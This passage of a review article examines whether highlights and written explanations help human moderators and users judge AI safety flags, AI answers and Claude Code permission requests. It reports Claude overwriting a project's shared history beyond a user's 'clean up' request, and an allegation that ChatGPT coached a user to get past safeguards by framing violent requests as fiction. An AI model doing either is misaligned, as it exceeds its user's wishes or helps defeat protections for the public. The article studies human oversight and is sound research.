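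An ordinary detector would probably score below even 0.60, because the researchers had trained these detectors to make their attributions resemble human marks. The paper also reports F1 scores for a second dataset, BullySent, where LIME did best with 0.45. But it describes that dataset as having no human marks, so it is unclear what the attributions were compared with.

Whether a moderator needs plausible or faithful marks depends on the task. Plausible marks help a moderator find the harmful passage in a long prompt, even if the detector flagged the prompt for the wrong reason. The moderator needs faithful marks to find out what that reason was.

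### Finding the harmful words by rewriting them

Lek and colleagues instead tested whether replacing the highlighted words makes an unsafe prompt safe, as it should if those words are what make it unsafe. Their detector, LLaDA-Guard, hides words in a text and predicts them twice, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The verdict is whichever assumption predicts the real words better. The detector is well suited to this test because it can also fill the gaps with words that would fit a safe prompt.

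The test ranks the words of a prompt by risk. LLaDA-Guard replaces the riskiest, and Qwen3Guard checks the result. This continues until Qwen3Guard no longer classifies the prompt as unsafe or the number of replacements reaches a limit. In one example, "describe the best ways to cause the end of the world" became "describe the best ways to understand the concept of the universe".

Leave-one-out did best, leading to a safe version of 60.7% of prompts at the highest of five limits, compared with 53.0% using LLaDA-Guard's own attention and 52.1% using attention from the best of the other detectors. Its lead was larger at the lowest limit, 37.6% against 21.3%, which suggests that leave-one-out was especially good at ranking the most important words first.

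The averages combine very different results from the three sets of prompts. On XSTest, a collection of short test prompts, leave-one-out and LLaDA-Guard's attention both reached 99%, so that set hardly separates the methods. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, leave-one-out reached 55% and attention 45%. On OpenAI's moderation set, leave-one-out reached only 17% and attention 15%. The process could have failed there because it chose the wrong words, because the harm was spread over too many words, or because the replacements were poor, and the test can't separate these causes.

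A more basic weakness is that the test uses another detector, Qwen3Guard, to classify rewrites as safe. A rewrite succeeds if it removes whatever triggers Qwen3Guard, which also overreacts to keywords. If both detectors overreact to the same word, the test will count that word as correctly located. Lek and colleagues describe the rewriting as a proof of concept, and they did not ask people whether the replaced words were the harmful ones.

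### Claims about reviewers and measurements of something else

Papers on attribution often justify highlights as useful to people. Lek and colleagues suggest that marked words would help when a user disputes a refusal. Dhara and Sheth present attributions as support for human moderation. *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning* recommends different methods for live moderation and for audits, but acknowledges that it tested none of them with moderators. These papers evaluate highlights by overlap with human marks, changes in a detector's score, successful rewrites or a few chosen examples. None of them compares moderators' decisions with and without the marks, so they don't show how much misplaced highlights lower people's accuracy.

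The same gap appears with written explanations. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reasons in internal numerical states. A separate small model can then write an explanation based on the conversation and those states. An AI judge rated up to 87.73% of these explanations acceptable, and in a check of 386 explanations, people agreed with the judge's rating 94.8% of the time.

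But when Liu and colleagues trained the small model on the conversation alone, the judge still accepted 83.75% of its explanations. A model with no access to the detector's reasoning could therefore have produced most of the acceptable explanations. They say that useful explanations need not be faithful, and they include a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict, which could lead a reviewer to make the same mistake.

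## Experiments with lay people judging social media posts

Little published research involves working moderators, as Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Most experiments on whether highlighted words change decisions instead recruit crowdworkers, members of the public who do short online tasks for small payments. Random assignment lets researchers attribute a clear difference between groups to what was on the screen, but trained moderators might not show the same difference.

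### Highlights from a model that was often wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked 480 crowdworkers to judge 48 comments each from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each comment, 54 other crowdworkers had already given a rating on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The 480 guessed what share of those raters had called it toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for each correct guess. The correct answers therefore came from a crowd's opinions, whereas a moderator applies a written policy.

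The highlights came from a neural network, now several generations old, that scored each comment and marked in red the text it counted as toxic. On an ordinary sample of comments, it chose the correct one of the four answers 86% of the time. Carton and colleagues picked a much harder sample, in which half the comments were toxic and half the model's answers were wrong according to the dataset's original labels. Judged against the new ratings from the 54 workers, the model was right only 37.5% of the time. People with no help were right 54.4% of the time.

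They wanted many mistakes for people to catch, and a model that nobody could profit from simply copying. If workers copied the model on a share q of the comments, without regard to who was right, their expected accuracy would be

(1 − q) × 54.4% + q × 37.5%.

If people blindly copied the model's answers on a fifth of the comments, their accuracy would fall to 51.0%. If the model were right 86% of the time, the same copying would raise their accuracy to 60.7%. An experiment with a strong model can therefore make highlights look useful even if they only lead people to agree with the model. In this experiment, highlights could raise accuracy only if people judged the comments better.

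There were six groups of 80 workers. One group saw only the comment, and three others also saw the model's prediction, its highlights or both. The last two groups saw the prediction with a different kind of highlight. For one group, the highlight marked the single most toxic passage. For the other, it marked any word that a simpler model had learned to treat as toxic, whatever the context. The instructions warned everyone who saw a prediction that the model was not entirely reliable. In the table's two error columns, a comment counts as toxic if most raters called it toxic.

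| What workers saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and one marked passage | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
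| Prediction and marked keywords | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Showing people only the model's prediction made them agree with the model about ten points more often. Their accuracy rose on the comments the model got right and fell on those it got wrong. Adding highlights to the prediction changed almost nothing. Accuracy was 52.4% with highlights and 52.5% without, and agreement with the model was 53.3% with highlights and 53.5% without. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so highlights probably had no large benefit in this task, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

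The highlights did save time. People who saw only the prediction took an average of 11.87 seconds per comment, and adding highlights cut this to 9.95. But people who saw neither took 10.16 seconds, so the highlights only removed a delay the prediction had caused.

The two simpler kinds of highlight did about as well as the full version. This is only weak evidence that the choice of attribution method doesn't matter, because the model classified about half the comments as harmless, so they had little or no colour in any version.

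### When unmarked text reads as safe

Highlights shown without a prediction had a clearer effect. With them, people missed 35.3% of toxic comments, up from 27.6%, and called 13.3% of harmless comments toxic, down from 17.9%. Both changes were statistically significant.

These group averages give a sensitivity (d') of 1.51 without highlights and 1.49 with them, while response bias (c) rises from 0.16 to 0.37. So people told the two kinds of comment apart about equally well, but the highlights made them more reluctant to call a comment toxic. In the invented queue of 100 prompts, highlights had the opposite effect and made the moderator more likely to uphold flags. The direction of the shift evidently depends on what the highlights mark and what they leave unmarked.

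This model usually highlighted nothing in comments to which it gave a low score. Workers knew that the algorithm was trying to highlight toxic content, so the absence of red implied that a comment was harmless. Consistent with this, highlights tended to make workers who also saw the model's predictions agree more with "non-toxic" predictions, where there was no red to inspect, and less with "toxic" ones, where they could look at the red words and decide that the model had overestimated the toxicity. Carton and colleagues conclude that people questioned the evidence in front of them more readily than a lack of evidence.

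They also suggest that people concentrated on the red words and neglected the black ones, which sometimes contained the toxic part. The error rates can't separate this from the effect of blank comments. The difference matters for moderation because a review queue holds only flagged items. Few of these would be entirely blank, so any effect of blank comments would mostly disappear, but neglect of the black words in marked items would remain. It would do the most damage in something like the long chemistry prompt with its one harmful request.

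With these error rates, highlights would raise the accuracy of the toxic-or-harmless decision by 4 percentage points if 4.5% of posts were toxic and lower it by 5 points if 80% were.

Carton and colleagues acknowledge that the model's artificially high error rate probably made workers more sceptical of it. Their design can show whether people can use highlights to catch mistakes when mistakes are frequent, but not how closely they check a flag after a long run of correct ones, when complacency should be worst.

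### Twelve tweets, all of them flagged

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a moderator's situation, because its 283 participants saw only flagged items. A detector had classified twelve tweets as anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19, and participants knew this. According to the dataset's labels, six of the flags were right and six were wrong. The researchers chose tweets for which the detector's confidence was lowest.

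One group saw no explanation. A second saw a saliency map, computed with LIME, that showed how much each word contributed to the detector's score. The third saw a counterfactual explanation, a slightly edited version of the tweet that the detector would not have flagged, with the changed words highlighted. The researchers wrote the edits by hand because those from language models were nonsensical or too far from the original.

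Comparing people's accuracy with saliency maps to their accuracy with no explanation would be directly relevant to moderation. Nguyen and colleagues plot the accuracy with no explanation but give no number for it. They say their main findings include only significant differences, and this comparison is not among them.

They do report that saliency maps led to significantly higher accuracy than counterfactuals, but the printed numbers are inconsistent. The mean accuracies are 47.59% and 46.51%, with standard deviations of 10.36 and 10.88 points. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation:

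d = (47.59 − 46.51) ÷ 10.6 ≈ 0.10.

The paper reports a d of 0.34, which would require a difference of about 3.6 points. With groups of about 95 people, a d of 0.10 would be far from significant. One of the numbers must be wrong, so the result is weak evidence.

A bigger problem is that, if the means are even roughly right, both groups averaged slightly less than 50%, the score a participant would have got by upholding all twelve flags without reading them. Participants may have found the tweets too ambiguous, or they may have defined hate differently from the two students who labelled the dataset. In either case, accuracy against those labels is a poor measure of whether the highlights helped.

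The study measured discomfort by having participants rate six negative feelings, such as sadness and anger, before and after the task. The total rose by 3.4 points without an explanation and by 1.7 points with a saliency map. The p-value of 0.033 is weak evidence because the study had five outcome measures and made several comparisons on each. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people could glance at the most hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. If so, discomfort rose less because of the same habit that leads a moderator to miss the phrase "In my novel".

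Participants took longer with either kind of explanation than with none, perhaps because tweets are too short for a map to save much searching.

### Highlights that name the kind of hate

A more recent experiment, *Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025), had a much better result. It used "intent tags", which mark a passage and label it as a threat, derogation, incitement to a hate crime, a negative comparison or general animosity. A smaller model tagged new posts after training on a set that GPT-4o had tagged. "Group tags" marked mentions of social groups, including insulting names for them.

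One hundred people each judged whether about 63 posts were hate speech. The posts came from a collection that includes a lot of implicit hate. The experiment had seven settings, including three controls with randomly chosen words or random probabilities.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random words in place of intent tags | 66% | 38.3 |
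| Group tags | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random words in place of group tags | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's probability | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random probability | 67% | 33.7 |

Intent tags raised accuracy by 12 points over plain text and by 13 over random highlights. The 12.9% lead of people over the classifier reported in the abstract is a relative figure; the classifier scored 70%, so the lead was nine points. If the decisions were spread evenly, each setting had about 900, and a 12-point difference would be several times the standard error, though repeated decisions by the same people on the same posts make the true uncertainty larger.

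The random controls make the finding more convincing. In the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words produced most of the gain. In this experiment it produced none, so the benefit of intent tags didn't come from the mere presence of colour. People also took longest with random highlights, perhaps because they tried to work out what the highlights meant.

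Blindly copying the classifier could have raised accuracy from 67% to 70% at most, so the tags must have also helped in some other way. The benefit may have come from the labels, since "threat", unlike plain red highlighting, suggests which rule to apply. The weak result for group tags fits this explanation, because people mention social groups in both hate and ordinary conversation.

The tags may instead have helped by giving away the answer. All five intent categories are kinds of hate, so if the tagger mostly left harmless posts blank, people could do well by calling every tagged post hateful. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how accurate that rule would have been. They also don't separate missed hate from harmless posts wrongly called hateful, or cases where the machine was right from cases where it was wrong. The gain could therefore be largest on posts the machine had not wrongly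 flagged.

The choice of posts may also have helped. Five senior moderators picked them from the tagged version of the collection, and the experiment used only those on which at least four agreed. This makes the correct answers more reliable but excludes disputed cases. The moderators may also have favoured posts whose tags made sense, whereas a real queue includes posts with bad tags.

The researchers recruited the 100 participants through the crowdwork site Clickworker, although the paper calls them moderators and an appendix describes them as trained professionals. A label such as "derogation" may also teach people without training what counts as hate speech. Professionals already know the categories, so they might gain less.

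### Explanations in sentences

Some hateful posts contain no word worth highlighting. In an experiment in *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023), one post tells someone that a thing is too heavy for her and that she should let one of the boys carry it. The prejudice is in the assumption that women are weak, so the researchers gave people a written explanation that named the targeted group and the implied stereotype.

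In one experiment, 454 crowdworkers chose one of four actions, from allowing to blocking, for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were easy, ten were subtly prejudiced, and ten looked offensive but were harmless, such as an angry complaint, full of swear words, about the weather. Participants saw only the name of the targeted group, an explanation by GPT-3.5, an explanation written by the researchers, or no explanation.

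With the researchers' explanations, overall accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.5%. It rose from 44.1% to 51.3% on the subtle posts and from 56.0% to 63.7% on the harmless posts that looked offensive, but fell by a point on the easy posts. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtle posts but lowered it by 2.1 points on the harmless ones, and overall accuracy stayed at 61.8%. All three kinds of help added four to five seconds to a decision that typically took about eleven seconds.

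The researchers wrote their explanations knowing the correct answers, so the results show how well people can do with help that is always right. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the four actions to a choice between toxic and harmless, people with these explanations still judged only 64.1% of the subtle posts correctly. People using a detector whose explanations are sometimes wrong can't be expected to do as well.

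GPT-3.5's explanations were wrong for four of the ten subtle posts, and at least one of these led people to worse decisions. The post joked that in Alabama a dating site and a family-history site are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 explained it as a harmless joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read this explanation, 39.8% chose the correct action, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right on 80% of the subtle posts. Newer models presumably make even fewer mistakes, but the experiment gives no reason to think that people are better at resisting the ones that remain.

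The study's results also depended on who took part. Average accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 67.3% across five groups of participants sorted by political views, with more liberal participants scoring higher. That gap is more than twice the overall gain from perfect explanations. Companies train their moderators to apply one set of rules, which should narrow such differences. The training might also teach moderators some of what the crowdworkers learned from the explanations.

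Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested persuasion more directly. They had GPT-3 explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. Across 100 tweets, 2,400 respondents rated hatefulness from 1 to 5, some with an explanation and some without.

People's scores shifted towards the GPT-3 argument they read, whether or not it was correct. Tweets that the dataset labelled as not hateful scored 3.16 on average with no explanation, 3.64 with a GPT-3 argument that they were hateful, and 2.73 with an argument that they were not. For tweets labelled as hateful, an argument that they were not hateful lowered the average score from 3.96 to 3.57.

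Wang and colleagues also report that explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets, but this figure is less reliable. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three people who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who had not. By design, the dataset's own annotators had split two to one on half of the tweets. A second group of three would often have reached a different verdict on such tweets even without an explanation.

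When people read both arguments side by side, their average ratings stayed close to the ratings given without explanations. Seeing both sides protected them from one-sided persuasion, but there is little evidence that they judged better than if they had read only the tweet. The most promising version, in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step for each side, averaged 173 words. Of the 300 people who rated tweets with it, 69 did not scroll to the end.

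Suspicion highlights also mark only the words that raise the score. A second colour could mark the words that lower it, and readers would take that in much faster than they could read 173 words. Carton and colleagues list the lack of such marks as a limitation of their experiment, and GPT-3's paragraphs are a distant substitute for them.

### Hiding the words instead of marking them

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) hid or softened hateful text instead of highlighting it, hoping to make moderation less distressing. Eighty Korean speakers, eleven of whom had moderated online communities, each decided whether to delete or keep 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Twenty participants saw the targeted group highlighted in grey and the offensive words underlined. For a second set of participants, a grey bar covered the targeted group. A third set read milder paraphrases of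 the offensive words, and a fourth had both changes but could click to reveal the original.

The harmless comments had similar marks on their main subjects and keywords, so participants couldn't judge a comment harmful just because it was marked, as they may have been able to do with the intent tags. But no group read plain text, so the experiment compares marking with hiding and can't show whether marking is better than leaving the text unmarked.

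Accuracy was 79% with marks, 75% with the target covered, 80% with paraphrases and 79% with the full system. These differences were not significant. People deleted 62% of hateful comments with marks and 71% with the full system. Park and colleagues present this as a slight advantage for the full system, although this difference wasn't significant either. Since overall accuracy was the same and half the comments were harmless, people must also have deleted more harmless comments with the full system. The averages imply that they deleted about 4% of harmless comments with marks and about 13% with the full system.

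Participants varied widely in how many hateful comments they deleted. Among the 20 who saw marks, one deleted 5% and another deleted 98%. With groups this small, a few unusually strict or lenient people could hide a real effect or create a false one.

Hiding the words did not protect people's mood. All four groups felt much worse after the 100 comments, and their mood and fatigue did not differ significantly, even though the groups with hidden words rated the comments as less hateful. This makes it harder to trust the lower discomfort that Nguyen and colleagues found with saliency maps after only twelve tweets.

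In interviews, many participants who saw the offensive words marked said they looked for explicit language and deleted comments that contained it. One said they focused on the underlined words. People who read paraphrases more often said they weighed the whole comment, for instance by asking whether a criticism had any reasoning behind it. They also took about 26 minutes to judge the 100 comments, compared with 18 for those who saw the words marked.

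## Professional moderators and working review queues

Professional moderators already know the rules that labelled marks may teach crowdworkers. Calabrese and colleagues therefore did not expect explanations to make experienced moderators more accurate, and mainly measured whether the explanations made them faster.

The participants were 25 Snapchat moderators. None was a new hire, and all had experience with abusive language and text-only posts. Each judged 2,400 English posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting they saw only the post. In another they also saw the policy rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, coloured tags marked parts of the post, and a legend explained the colours. For example, in a post that called immigrants parasites, one tag would mark "immigrants" as the target and as a protected group, and another would mark "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

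The order of the settings varied across moderators. Each block of 800 posts appeared in each setting a third of the time, so an easy block couldn't produce a difference between settings. The table compares each kind of help against the plain post.

| | Policy rule | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 seconds | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
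| Moderators significantly slower | 7 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Used it consistently | 2 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Used it only when in doubt | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Ignored it | 3 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| Preferred this setting | 2 of 25 | 21 of 25 |

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and the tags saved about 1.3 seconds, or 7.4% of that time. The standard error is 0.32 seconds, so the true saving is probably between about 0.7 and 2 seconds. The policy rule saved no time, probably because most moderators already knew it and seldom looked at it.

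The results for individual moderators are harder to interpret. All three who were slower with tags had started the experiment with them. Of the 16 who saw tags later, seven were faster with them and none was slower. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, so everyone may have needed time to adjust at the start. Varying the order of the settings roughly cancels this effect in the average, but not in an individual's results.

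On a queue of 1,000 posts, the tags would save about 22 minutes out of five hours, enough to review 8% more posts. That gain is useful but small compared with the shortage of moderators. In simulations by Tonneau and colleagues, review teams prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech, and reaching a similar level of protection took at least ten times as many moderators for Arabic as for German.

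### Why unchanged accuracy is only mildly reassuring

Neither kind of help changed accuracy significantly, even on harmless posts and on violations shown with a wrong explanation. Crowdworkers in other experiments had accepted wrong explanations in such cases.

Calabrese and colleagues used tags made by people, because the best published model at the time produced tags with an F1 score of only 53%. They then added mistakes on purpose, so that in each setting 80% of the posts were violations with correct explanations, 10% were violations with wrong ones, and 10% were harmless posts with explanations that made them look like violations. One harmless post repeated an insult about women and answered it with "Shut up". The correct tags marked "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult, but the altered version left those words unmarked. A suspicion highlight would mislead in the same way if it coloured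 "poisons" in the landlord prompt and left "In my novel" black.

Only the harmless posts could reveal over-reliance. When the researchers altered the tags on a violation, they made sure the new tags still described a violation, so a moderator who trusted them would still give the right answer. In each setting, that leaves 80 informative posts for each of the 25 moderators, or 2,000 decisions. If the researchers pooled these decisions, their test would probably have detected a change of about four percentage points, or somewhat more after allowing for each moderator making many of the decisions. A large increase in wrongly upheld flags is therefore unlikely under these conditions, but a small one is possible.

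The answer key is another weakness. Someone who called all 800 posts violations would have scored 90%, while the moderators scored between 73.13% and 92.13% on plain posts. The lowest-scoring moderator disagreed with the key on 215 posts. The key listed only 80 posts as harmless, so that moderator must have cleared at least 135 posts that it listed as violations.

An experienced moderator seems unlikely to overlook so much hate speech. The labels came from crowdsourced annotations made under another organisation's rules, which the researchers had matched to Snapchat's policy, perhaps imperfectly. Calabrese and colleagues point out that platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the ground truth. Random errors in the labels would make any real difference between settings look smaller, so they could hide a small benefit or harm.

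The tags also gave more information than suspicion highlights do, because they showed both where the problem was and what kind of violation it was. The policy rule gave the kind of violation but not its location, and it saved no time. The experiment did not test plain colour highlights, which show only the location, so it can't show whether a detector's highlights would save time too.

Even the moderators who liked the tags said they sometimes had to read the whole post for context. When asked what usually makes decisions hard in their regular work, they named slang, unknown words or symbols, and a lack of cultural context. Highlighting an unfamiliar symbol might help a moderator notice it, but they would still have to find out what it means.

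Two years after Calabrese and colleagues published these results, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, still described "a dearth of research directly engaging the human experts" in the field. They held six-hour workshops with 43 specialists in areas such as child safety and violent extremism. The specialists hoped AI would help detect harmful content and improve moderators' wellbeing, but the workshops did not measure anyone's decisions.

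### Who reviews flagged conversations with chatbots

Many of the people who read chatbot conversations do so to improve a product, not to decide whether a flagged user broke the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describe people who read users' prompts to help OpenAI improve its models. Smith (2025) reports that contractors do similar work for Meta and often see users' real names and phone numbers. The size of this workforce therefore doesn't indicate how many people review flags.

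At OpenAI, a separate group with limited access to users' information reviews flagged conversations. In cases that need closer review, staff assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says a single message may seem harmless even when a long conversation, or several together, reveals something worrying. Highlights computed for one message would not show such a pattern. A tool could score the whole history instead, but the moderator might then see highlighted words scattered over weeks of chats.

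Some investigations rely on evidence outside the text. In one threat report, OpenAI describes a group of banned accounts, probably from China, that helped write sales pitches for social media monitoring tools. OpenAI's evidence included when the accounts were active, which matched the working day in mainland China.

No AI company appears to have published a test of whether highlighted words help its reviewers, and the companies say little about what reviewers see on their screens. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that specialised versions of Claude detect violations, but its overview gives no accuracy figures for human reviewers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions human oversight as a protection against mistakes but gives no error rate, and it refers readers to separate spreadsheets for the data. OpenAI's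 *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) tells users how to appeal but not how often appeals succeed.

Anthropic does publish the number of successful appeals. The table combines its figures for three half-years, taken from its first and second reports for 2025 and its report for early 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
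|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate of appeals tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The mix of bans may also have changed, since Anthropic can ban people for opening an account in an unsupported country as well as for what they write. The appeal success rates are not error rates, and the totals don't separate bans that a person decided from automatic ones.

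### The Tumbler Ridge case

Highlights would probably have made little difference to OpenAI's decision to ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker without telling the police, because the reviewers had already found the violent text. The attacker described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.

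Highlights could have helped the moderators decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy, because that depended mostly on what she had written and they could have found the relevant passages more easily. To decide whether to tell the police, they had to judge whether she meant it and was about to act. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

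OpenAI later made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention the target, means or timing of an attack. Those are the details a detector could most easily highlight. Under the new criteria, reviewers have to recognise danger in some conversations without them, and a moderator who took the absence of red highlights as a sign of safety would get these cases wrong.

Fiction makes the judgement harder still. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes an article in the magazine Mother Jones alleging that ChatGPT had told the user how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the allegation is true, it also complicates using a second colour for words that lower a detector's score. In the landlord prompt, that colour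 might fall on "In my novel" and reassure the moderator, but anyone can type those words, and only the rest of the conversation could show whether there was a novel.

The public record doesn't yet show what the reviewers saw when they made their decision, and many facts of the case remain in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, claiming that the company's leaders did not act on their staff's advice to contact the police. The province bases this claim on Wall Street Journal reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has maintained that the case did not meet its threshold. The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered the company to hand over documents about its policies and the user's interactions with its products. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, as The Canadian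 Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The case is also a poor test of the new criteria because OpenAI already knew about the shooting when it said it would now refer the same account to the police. Other users may have written similar things and harmed nobody. Unless we know how many of them the new criteria would refer, we can't tell whether reviewers have become better at recognising danger (sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or only readier to report it (response bias).

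### Approving an AI agent's commands

AI agents have created another kind of review work, for which a company has published error rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The user's role is like a moderator's, except that no detector has flagged the command and most commands are harmless, so approving is usually right.

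Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. The figure had reached 97% by the time of *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number is an error rate, because a perfectly careful user might also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests they read some requests more closely than others, although they may reject a plan just because they would rather do the work differently.

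Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people miss. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed only six that testers refused.

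The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own projects and a mistake would not have hurt them. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But the gap is so large that neither problem is likely to explain all of it. Anthropic separately analyzed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker, because users had chosen the mode themselves and may have used the two for different work.

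Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests in general, then d' was about 0.8 and c about 1.5, counting refusal as the "violation" answer. On this rough estimate, the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and leaned heavily towards approval.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more requests. This looks like the complacency that Bainbridge and others describe, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. Without the refusal rate for harmless commands, it is also unclear whether testers became worse at recognising danger or just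 approved everything more readily.

Anthropic's experiment didn't include highlights, but they might help in the conditions it tested. The commands were short and the danger was obvious, so most testers who missed it probably hadn't read them carefully. A red highlight on the dangerous part of a rare command might have made them stop. If highlights also appeared on dozens of routine commands a day, users would probably learn to click past them.

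Highlights would help less with the automatic check's own mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as permitted by the user. For example, a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude decides to overwrite the project's shared history. Highlighting the command would show the user which part is risky, but to decide whether to allow it, the user needs to compare it with the original request, which may be far up the screen.

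## Experiments on checking answers written by AI

Colours that link an AI's output to the request behind it might make that comparison easier. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tried this on maths and reading questions in *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought). The AI model first repeats the question and tags the facts it treats as important. It then writes a step-by-step answer with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. Software turns the tags into coloured support highlights.

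Participants in experiments like this one have to accept or reject a machine's conclusion, as moderators do, usually while seeing the same machine's highlights. Unlike moderators, they don't take action against anyone.

### Faster checking, more mistakes accepted

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 students, who each judged whether ten AI answers were correct. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones, which were the same answers with the highlight tags and colours removed. The answers came from a pool of 120, half to school-style maths problems and half to questions about a passage of text. Half of each kind were wrong. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

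The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's averages. Accepting an answer counts as "yes", so a negative c means a leaning towards accepting.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 62.38 | 47.26 |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.82% | 84.48% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.21% | 54.83% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 27.79% | 45.17% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.39 | 1.14 |
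| Response bias, c | −0.11 | −0.45 |

Students took about a quarter less time with highlights. But they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without highlights, and were somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This looks more like complacency than easier checking, which should have helped them catch more mistakes.

The sample is small, and students varied a lot. On wrong answers, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points without highlights and 30 with them. If those figures describe differences between students and the groups were about equal in size, the standard error is nearly 7 points for the 17-point fall on wrong answers and about 6 points for the 6-point rise on correct answers. So the highlights probably did harm on wrong answers, but their apparent benefit on correct answers could easily be due to chance.

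The scoring may also have exaggerated both changes. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a rejection, which counted as a success if the AI was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower, so they presumably ran out of time more often. If timeouts made up 10% of answers without highlights and 3% of answers with them, excluding them would remove the benefit, since both groups would have accepted about 87% of correct answers. The harm would remain, because students would have rejected 69% of wrong answers without highlights and 53% with them.

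Some of the wrong answers that students accepted show how this can happen. In one reading question, the AI had to count a kicker's field goals in the last quarter of an American football game. It counted two and missed a third, which it had also not highlighted in the passage. A student who checked the answer against the highlighted facts would have found no mismatch.

In a maths problem, the AI highlighted the right facts but multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The colours correctly marked the numbers as coming from the question, but they didn't show whether the multiplication was right.

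### How often the AI has to be right

If p is the share of AI answers that are correct, a checker's overall accuracy is

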